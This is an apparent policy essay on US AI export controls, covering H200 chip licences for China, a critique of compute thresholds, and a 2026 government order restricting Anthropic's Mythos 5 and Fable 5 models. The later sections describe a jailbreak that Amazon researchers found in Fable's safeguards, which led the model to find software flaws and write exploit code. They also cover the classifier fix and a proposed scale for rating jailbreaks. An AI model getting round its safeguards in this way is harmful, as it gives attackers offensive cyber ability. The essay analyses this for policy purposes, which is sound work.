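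Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November, a week after Huang resigned, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs.

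Two days later Congress published the licensing records. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be 13.9 billion, more than 17 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a country such as Poland over three years.

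Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers. BIS allowed Tencent 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD 4,000, together 31 percent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some joined it only after BIS had approved their licences. Approving listed companies did not in itself break the January rule, because BIS tests buyers against its own lists and definition of a military user. Citing the approvals, Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review.

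Some evidence supports his suspicion. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. BIS replied that several agencies take part in these decisions, and the analyst Stacy Rasgon pointed out that it had approved only about one chip in four. That share suggests BIS was not approving everything, but it does not show what the reviewers were worried about. They could have cut the orders to protect American supply, which the rule also told them to do.

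In early December 2026, Nvidia could in principle still sell H200s under license, but it was not selling any. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about the exports, then withdrew, and agreed again after the committee's Republican chairman threatened to compel him, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026).

### The "LLM mirage"

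Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, offer an explanation of how a chip that BIS had treated as too dangerous to sell became one it would license for a fee. The mirage of the title is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it, so that restricting computing power is enough to prevent misuse. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots.)

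They trace the belief to a series of research results. Computer scientists found that language models improved predictably as developers increased model size, data and computing power. Later work seemed to show that some abilities appeared suddenly once models were large enough, which made it natural to fear that a rival would cross such a threshold. Ben Buchanan, who called data, algorithms and computing power the "AI Triad", then argued that computing power gave the United States a special advantage, because a few companies make advanced chips and officials can control their export.

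Gupta and Reddie accept much of this, but they object that policymakers then went from treating computing power as a bottleneck for leading AI research to treating it as a measure of how easily someone could turn a system into a weapon. Their clearest example is the 2023 executive order on AI. Its drafters worried about weapons and cyber attacks but wrote a reporting rule based on training operations, without specifying how the two were connected.

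In their view, this gap has political consequences. If a government has stated the harm it wants to prevent, anyone who wants to loosen a control has to argue that the harm is unlikely or that the control does not prevent it. When the government has set only a numerical threshold, the debate is about whether that number is good for business. They point to the repeal of the diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department justified by the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomacy. They also cite the H200 decision, writing that because officials had never defined weaponization, no "stable evidentiary burden" limited the reversal, and security became "a label attached to whatever threshold was convenient".

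They also think the number gives false reassurance, because dangerous systems can fall far below it. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones that is about 14 times less powerful than an H200. Gupta and Reddie's other example is Zhousidun, a set of labelled images that originated in China and is meant to train a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Its name is the Chinese word for Aegis, the American naval air-defence system.

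They argue that such systems could matter more in a war than a chatbot. The United States relies on expensive ships and aircraft, and an opponent who can destroy them with cheap drones does not need to match American spending on data centres. A small model can help such an opponent by making its drones more likely to hit their targets.

Finally, they object to who gains from the current approach. When rules depend on data centres and chips, the companies that own them supply most of the evidence and have the most influence over what counts as a risk. Smaller laboratories struggle with the cost of compliance. Poorer countries get fewer chips, while exporters still sell surveillance systems that need no large model to some of those countries' governments.

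### A definition and a set of tests

Gupta and Reddie propose to define AI weaponization by effects. A system qualifies if someone intentionally uses it for any of the purposes below, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to serve them, whatever its developer intended:

- causing physical, digital or psychological harm
- creating an asymmetric advantage in conflict, which means letting a smaller force neutralise a larger one
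- materially facilitating either of these, by reducing the skill, time or resources that someone needs

The word "immediate" is meant to protect ordinary research. A crop-monitoring model would not count if it needed substantial retraining to identify military targets, but it would count if it needed only a minor modification. The definition does not depend on computing power.

The approach comes from the law of armed conflict. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, states must check whether using a new weapon would be lawful, and that depends on its effects and expected use rather than on what it is made of. On this view, computer code or a virus can count as a weapon.

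They want the government to apply the definition by running benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do. Each would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. In a chemical weapons test, a model would have to invent a new poison and a workable way to make it, since describing a known one proves little. A cyber test would measure how long a model takes to find a flaw in deliberately vulnerable software, and how often its attack works. A military test might measure how well a system finds targets in overhead images when its sensors are damaged or jammed. They contrast these benchmarks with an existing one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which mainly tests whether a model knows dangerous facts.

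The tests would be "live", meaning that researchers would keep repeating them with the best methods available. A chipmaker that wanted an export licence for a new product would have to lend it to the testers, and companies with large private datasets would have to provide samples. Academics would use these chips and data to build the most capable systems they could. If they found that a cluster of mid-range chips could be used to find software flaws automatically, the Commerce Department would have to change its chip thresholds at once. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, would design the tests. A secure version of the National AI Research Resource, a government project to give researchers access to computers, would host them.

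Gupta and Reddie admit that developers could tune their systems to the benchmarks, that a central testing body could become a bottleneck, and that deciding what to test is a political choice.

### Could BIS write a rule from it?

The definition on its own is too broad for that. Leading general models can already find and exploit software flaws, so they have an immediate capability to cause digital harm and would all count as weaponized. Gupta and Reddie say the definition can leave out a large model used for harmless purposes if there is no credible way to misuse it, but there is always a credible way to misuse a model that can write working attacks. They also count intelligence analysis and logistics as possible sources of asymmetric advantage, provided the capability could plausibly change the outcome of a war. But a program that gets ammunition to the front a day earlier might do that,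 and so might the commercial delivery software it came from.

The definition may be too narrow in other places. It seems to exclude Zhousidun, one of the paper's two main examples, because Zhousidun is a dataset, not an AI system, and can't find a ship until someone trains a model on it. The definition would cover that model. Chips are even harder to fit in, because a chip has no capability to cause harm until someone runs software on it. An exporter would also struggle with the crop-monitoring example, since "substantial" retraining could mean an afternoon's work or a year's.

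The definition covers two parts of a threat model, capability and harm. It does not name an actor or a route, or require an estimate of how much a control would reduce the harm. ECRA's phrase "capable of being used" has similar limits.

The benchmarks are a better basis for a rule because a test with a pass mark gives exporters a definite line. Someone still has to choose the mark, and a 60 percent success rate at finding flaws is as arbitrary as a TPP of 4,800, but it would at least measure something people fear. Running a benchmark on chips just above and just below the limit would show what, if anything, the extra speed lets a weapons designer do.

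That answer could be a problem for the whole scheme. As algorithms improve, a given task needs less powerful hardware, so live benchmarks would steadily lower the chip thresholds, whereas officials in the 1990s kept raising theirs. The Stanford researchers argued in 1995 that a threshold is useless if it is set below the speed of machines that a government cannot keep from its rivals. Gupta and Reddie want the thresholds to cover "the hardware actually required for weaponization". If that hardware includes the Jetson Orin, BIS would have to control chips about as fast as those in many gaming computers, and their proposal includes no step for checking whether this is possible.

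### Would a clearer harm have survived the bargaining?

Defining the harm precisely probably would not have kept the chip controls in place by itself. When the government restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, it was reportedly worried about a fairly specific harm, that China would build a supercomputer with diverted chips, yet it relented within three months. This is an imperfect test because the public learned the reason from a company's notice to investors, not from a published rule that officials had to defend. But the controls of the 1990s support the same conclusion. In 2000 President Clinton loosened the computer control after conceding that faster machines had military uses, and his administration gave up most encryption controls although nobody had disproved the harm to intelligence gathering.

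China's leverage did not depend on how the United States defined the harm either. If Washington needed rare earths, a well-documented case against selling the H20 would have made the concession more painful, but Washington would still have needed the metals. A clear estimate of the harm might even have made it easier to judge what the concession was worth.

In 2022 the Biden administration said it wanted "as large a lead as possible" in key technologies. That goal was vague too, because officials who share it can disagree in good faith about whether selling last year's chip extends or shortens the lead. It also shows that industrial competition was part of the policy from the start, well before anyone negotiated over the H200. Gupta and Reddie instead describe a security policy that drifted into industrial policy.

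A definition of the harm would constrain officials more if the law required them to respond to it. Suppose BIS had published a finding in 2022 that chips above a certain speed let Chinese engineers complete a particular kind of missile simulation, and Congress required it to address that finding before loosening the control. In January 2026 BIS would have had to dispute the finding or openly accept the risk. ECRA does not require BIS to address earlier findings, and it exempts rules that loosen controls from public comment.

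Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed a different remedy in December 2025 when he introduced the AI Overwatch Act. Lawmakers would get notice of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, with a 30-day period for oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January (Roll Call, 2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it, endorsing a post that said it would handicap the President's ability to position the country favourably against China (ArcaMax). The bill would make bargaining harder by giving Congress a say, but it doesn't define any harm. Its trigger is a chip's performance, the kind of proxy that Gupta and Reddie criticise.

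### Small systems and large chips

Gupta and Reddie write that they "do not claim that compute is irrelevant". Their examples show how much an army can already do with less computing power, but not that selling the H200 does little damage, as some people might conclude. A drone that runs on a Jetson is dangerous whether or not China has H200s, and the reason to worry about selling China the H200 is what it would add to what its army can already do.

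Running at 40 percent of full speed, the 150,000 chips BIS approved for Tencent could perform 9.4 × 10^26 operations in about six months, which is as much computation as Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-6 Astra. The chips could also run many copies of a large model at once. The hackers Anthropic caught in September 2025 depended on an American company's servers, where the company could watch them and close their accounts. A Chinese agency with access to a cluster of H200s could run, without that supervision, the best model it could get. Jetsons would not be a practical substitute in any number.

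Gupta and Reddie also cite two Chinese models, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1, as proof that good algorithms can make up for weaker chips that comply with export rules. The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks because the company built R1 on V3, which it had trained on H800s. These chips were nearly equivalent to the H100, and BIS banned them in October 2023. This is evidence that the 2022 threshold was badly designed, and it is equally consistent with a case for stricter limits.

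The small systems undermine part of BIS's reasoning, because its 2023 list of harms included drones and automatic target recognition. If a Jetson Orin has a fourteenth of the H200's speed, its TPP is about 1,130, below every limit BIS set for data-centre chips that year. The controls therefore do little to stop an army from putting a target-recognition model on a drone. They might slow the model's development, since engineers can use large clusters to simulate flights or label pictures, but Gupta and Reddie's figures cover the hardware that runs the Ukrainian models, not the hardware used to develop them. Until someone measures the effect on development, the government should probably not count drones among the main harms its chip limits prevent.

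### Security arguments on both sides of the H200

People who favour broad limits on computing power respond to the demand for a defined harm by arguing that the same chip can recommend videos or plan air strikes, depending only on the software. A rule that permits some uses and forbids others requires officials to see how the chips are used, a difficulty central to Allen's argument for denying them to all of China. Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf also supported controls regardless of application. Benchmarks do not help distinguish permitted from forbidden uses, because a fast general-purpose chip would do well on nearly all of them.

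In a speech reported by The Ripon Society (2026), Mast said that Congress would have no business telling chip companies where to sell if these chips were for "kids playing Halo on Xbox", but they were not. At a hearing in January 2026, he said that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely. The expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but they too warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

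The argument is sound about enforcement, but it doesn't establish where controls should stop. Mast's own statements show the difficulty. In February he said his goal was "no Chinese military end-users" (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026)). BIS's certification would achieve that if buyers told the truth. But he also wanted to keep American AI from strengthening China's economy, and no end-user rule could do that. When his committee advanced a bill on chip security, he said that advanced AI chips drive "everything taking place on the battlefields" of Iran, Russia and Ukraine, and shape decisions about nuclear weapons (House Foreign Affairs Committee). Gupta and Reddie's evidence about the Jetson suggests that the battlefield claim is wrong for Ukraine.

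Democrats who opposed the sales were no more exact about the harm. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded the licensing records because of the chips' "significant military application potential" (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks). Senator Chuck Schumer said that Trump was giving China what it needed to "win the AI race" (quoted in Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Nvidia has said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips. But if the military can use civilian companies' chips, purchase records would not show all the chips available to it.

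Some of the missing detail may be secret. In April 2026 the CIA, the National Security Agency and two departments privately briefed members of Congress on what the controls had achieved. Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said afterward that the controls on chips and chipmaking machines had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee (2026)). Their claim agrees with what CSIS found from public evidence in 2024, but it concerns America's lead in AI and does not establish how far the controls have held back any Chinese weapon.

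Supporters of the sales also made a security argument. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 percent to zero, and that measures that hurt China can also hurt America (Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025)). In April 2026 he called conceding that market "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The reasoning behind this, and behind Kessler's remark about the American technology ecosystem, is that Chinese companies with Nvidia chips will write their software for them and buy less from Huawei. Nvidia could then spend the revenue on staying ahead, and China would still depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

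Each step is plausible, but none of these officials or executives estimated how much the sales would slow Huawei down. The effect could be small as long as Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand for AI chips, because companies short of chips will buy from both Nvidia and Huawei. In that case the H200s would add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei.

Beijing's import limits are the best available evidence on this point, and they give both sides some support. Chinese officials turned away chips that their companies wanted, which suggests that they also saw Nvidia as a threat to Chinese chipmakers. But Washington cannot make China dependent on American chips if Beijing refuses to let them in. By November 2026, too few H200s had reached the mainland to test whether sales would produce the feared military gains or the hoped-for dependence.

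## The June 2026 order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell advanced chips to China. On 12 June it told Anthropic that foreign nationals anywhere, including in allied countries, could not use the company's two newest models without a licence. Rozenshtein notes that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government withdrew the order after eighteen days, and people still disagree about what officials feared.

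### Before the launch

Anthropic first released a Mythos model in April. The model can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. Anthropic therefore gave it at first only to 12 American technology and financial firms, so they could repair their own systems before attackers got similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 American software companies joined this programme, Project Glasswing, that the government then approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others.

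One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls at that point but held off after Anthropic cut off the company's access. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before the June launch.

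The NSA had reason to be alarmed. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the agency's director, Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Associated Press later reported a milder version. According to The Standard's summary, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*, the model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a testing exercise, some of them within hours. This is a weaker claim because a vulnerability can be found without being used to break in. The NSA declined to comment, according to the AP story on KIRO 7.

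### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that these include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. The company set them to block many harmless requests as well, as a margin for error.

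Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round some of the safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

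Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events of the next day. Officials spoke to Anthropic for hours but could not persuade it to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. Its older models stayed available.

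Lutnick apparently wanted the models taken offline. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the letter would require this, he called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If so, the order probably distinguished between foreigners and Americans more because of the law than because of the danger. Export control law gives the Commerce Department power over foreigners' access to technology, but no similar power over what Americans use at home.

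### The letter

Lutnick required an individual licence for any export of the two models to any country, or to any "'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The legal grounds he cited were the interim controls on emerging technologies in section 4817 and the military intelligence clause in section 744.22.

News organisations that obtained the letter disagreed about whether Lutnick had given a reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he cited that risk, with China and Russia among the countries of concern. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions are fair. Lutnick named a class of user, taken from the regulation he was relying on, but as Harvard Law Review's *Is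 Access to Fable an Export?* points out, he did not explain which military intelligence work the models would make possible.

The regulation covers the military intelligence services of a few countries, but the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls that combination unprecedented. A customer soon sued, arguing in part that using a model on Anthropic's servers is not an export.

### Two accounts of the danger

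David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, set out the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. Rozenshtein and Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, both quote the post. Unnamed officials added more in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic replied the day the letter arrived, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and people close to the company gave some further details.

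| Question | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models also find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, Amodei would neither fix the bypass nor withdraw the model | No, the company never refused to resolve the issue |
| Should Anthropic have released Fable? | It knew a bypass was possible and released the model anyway | The government had tested Fable and approved the release |
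| Why restrict only these models? | No other model is as capable as Mythos | Other models can do what the bypass made Fable do |

Anthropic and the officials were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. Officials seem to have been more concerned about what the safeguards were still blocking, because someone who can get round them in one place might be able to do so in another.

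Anthropic's reply is that jailbreaks vary in breadth. A narrow one makes a model do one thing it should refuse, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic, which considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, also conceded that someone would probably find one eventually.

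The public evidence favours Anthropic on the smaller question of what Amazon had found. Anthropic later ran the same tests on other models, and its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do this too.

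Anthropic stood to benefit from these results. Two outside experts broadly agreed with the company, though neither was neutral. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised an open letter against the order, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and thought the findings did not look unique to Anthropic's models.

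Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, described a demonstration that found some minor flaws but left out the code for exploiting one of them, which Anthropic did not mention until 30 June. Security teams routinely write such code, but it is closer to what Sacks was describing than a list of flaws would be.

The government never published evidence for its view that the jailbreak was more serious. *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* (Matteo Wong, The Atlantic, 2026) quotes a White House spokesperson who called the jailbreak "very serious" but said the details were classified.

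Officials talked more freely about Anthropic's conduct. One complained to Axios that the company "took the wrong fork" at every opportunity. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. How a company responds to a warning affects how far anyone should rely on it to fix the next problem, although a dismissive manner is not itself a security threat.

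### Which parts of a threat model the government stated

Lutnick's letter named the military intelligence services of China, Russia and some other countries. Albergotti reports that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having already used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the order. Concern about either actor does not explain why Anthropic's own foreign engineers needed a licence.

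In his post, Sacks described one route, in which a user gets around Fable's safeguards and reaches the abilities they restrict. That route does not apply to Mythos 5, which the public could not use. A more plausible route for Mythos 5 is that an approved partner gives someone else access, as officials had feared in the Korean case. But no official explained on the record why that danger required a new order in June.

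The government could have made a better case about capability than it did. According to The Next Web (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 outperforms all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), argued that the company had made the government's case for it by advertising how dangerous its product was. But all of this concerns the model without Fable's safeguards. The order also depended on how much of that ability the public could reach through Fable, and the government published nothing about that.

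The harm has to be inferred from an official's statement in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Presumably the fear was that foreign spies would break into those systems, but nobody estimated how likely that was or how much damage it might do.

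Officials did not address how much the order would reduce the harm. Anthropic already barred users in China. If the company had managed to block only the users it knew to be foreign, a Chinese intelligence officer posing as an American could have kept using Fable. Any such officer lost access only because everyone did, and could also have switched to another model.

These reasons would have called for different remedies. A better classifier would deal with Amazon's jailbreak, but it would not protect weak government networks from whoever finds the next one. If those networks were the problem, the order should have lasted until the agencies had repaired them, whatever Anthropic did. Suspicion of one Chinese group would justify closer checks on Anthropic's partners. If the concern was foreign military intelligence in general, the order had no clear end, because those services will still want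 the model next year.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis for his finding of an unacceptable risk, the technical tests behind it, and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard.

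### How the order ended

Anthropic's engineers arrived in Washington on the weekend of the shutdown. The company hoped to prove that it had resolved the problem and that only fine-tuning remained. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), disagreed and asked for further fixes, according to the official who spoke to Axios.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards,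 came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the model, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 was restored for a set of American organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply its other partners, but it continued to consult the government about them.

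The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. The figure does not cover other techniques, including undiscovered ones. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request to Fable, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The fix made little difference to security if Anthropic is right that the bypass was harmless, and it dealt with only a small part of the problem if officials were right that the bypass was a sign of worse to come.

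According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it weakens the case for the order, because officials had found the earlier version unacceptable. It is also a little surprising, because CAISI had just rejected the company's first fixes, though testers can think a system is strong overall and still insist that its owner fix a particular weakness.

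In *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Lutnick's terms committed Anthropic to looking for and fixing security problems, telling the government about malicious use, and helping to write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

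With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company has begun to draft a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily someone else could discover or obtain the technique

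The first criterion is equivalent to marginal risk, and the last two describe part of the route. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Officials might have disputed that score, but on 12 June the two sides had no agreed scale for scoring the finding.

### Urgency and secrecy

The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they could know how bad the problem was. Anthropic had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If Amazon's technique had been the start of a universal jailbreak, attackers could have collected working exploits every day while officials prepared a public case, and no later order could have recalled them. Publishing the technique would have made matters worse. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily bypass its safeguards,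 Fable might pose risks large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology.

The order was also easy to reverse, and a pause of a few days needs less proof than a permanent ban. But this argument is much stronger for the first weekend than for the third week, when the government had tested the model and still had not explained publicly what it feared.

A need to keep a technique from the public also does not explain why Anthropic received so little in writing. The company understands its model better than anyone and had to help with the repair. Yet as of 12 June, officials had given it only verbal evidence, and it was working from a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order.

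The opposite complaint, that an unstated threat gives a company nothing definite to fix, is only partly right in this case. By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to repair a particular jailbreak or withdraw the model, which is a definite request. Anthropic also knew enough about the technique to train a classifier against it, but it did not know how good the repair had to be. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that without perfect safeguards the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", which an engineer cannot test for.

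Secrecy also made it harder to rule out retaliation against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that breaking with Anthropic had been right. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. If the government had published its reasoning, outsiders could have checked whether it applied equally to OpenAI. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. He pointed out that the same administration wanted to export advanced chips to China.

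Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, faced questions about the evidence at a House hearing in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, because is-informed letters do not require such a review.

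Kessler also pointed to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not do so. Because of that warning, the process is not entirely voluntary. OpenAI had already released its next model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had no published threshold to work from.

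### The cost to defenders

Many security professionals thought the order made American networks less safe. More than 80 had signed Stamos's open letter by 14 June, and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers argued that finding flaws and proving they are real is everyday defensive work, and that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers would not give up similar tools just because Americans had. The first control on intrusion software had the same problem.

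The shutdown also affected the government. Defense One (2026) reported that it could disrupt some of the NSA's work with Mythos, although the agency had reportedly pushed for the controls. Allied countries lost a tool they had been using to protect their systems. Lutnick's letter of 26 June partly addressed the objection by restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but they had been without it for two weeks.

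Moussouris argued that no fix could stop the behaviour Amazon had reported without making Fable less useful to defenders. The new classifier's false alarms suggest she was right, though Anthropic says it is working to reduce them.

How much defenders lost is harder to judge, because nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired during the shutdown. Anthropic's strongest argument against the order was that older models could find the flaws in Amazon's report just as well. If so, defenders could use those models for the same routine work while Fable was offline, which limits the damage the order can have done. The serious loss was in the harder work that only Mythos could do, which was also what officials least wanted a foreign intelligence service to be able to copy.

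## Whether weights and hosted access can lawfully be licensed

Anthropic complied with the June order, and one of its customers sued. Lawyers have since argued over whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, and whether the powers Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited could support a restriction on every foreign person. The argument over whether the constitutional right to free speech protects model weights goes back to the encryption disputes of the 1990s.

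### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models, according to his letter, as seen by Bloomberg. But when a lawyer in Toronto uses Fable, the weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. If that is not an export, the order did not restrict it, and Anthropic could in theory have kept serving her. Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, however, so the company had good reason not to try.

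BIS had already dealt with similar questions in three advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how it interprets its rules. In 2009 it wrote that renting out computing power over a network is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In 2011 it concluded that such a provider does not need deemed export licences for the foreign technicians who maintain its systems. The 2014 opinion concerned software that customers use remotely. According to Mayer Brown, BIS's position is that remote access is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry relied on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website in late June 2026.

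Advisory opinions are not law, and BIS can change its position. It wrote these about rented computers and ordinary business software, years before anyone could ask a program to write a working attack, so officials could reasonably argue that Mythos is different. But a private letter to one company is an odd way to abandon a view that a whole industry had planned around.

The essay in Harvard Law Review focuses on the word "release", on which the deemed export rule depends. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so being able to access it is not enough. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. If no release takes place, Commerce had no authority over foreign users in the United States. It probably did have authority over Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights, so the order had its strongest legal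 basis against them. No official had publicly described these engineers as a danger, and Rozenshtein points out that Anthropic might need them to fix the problem.

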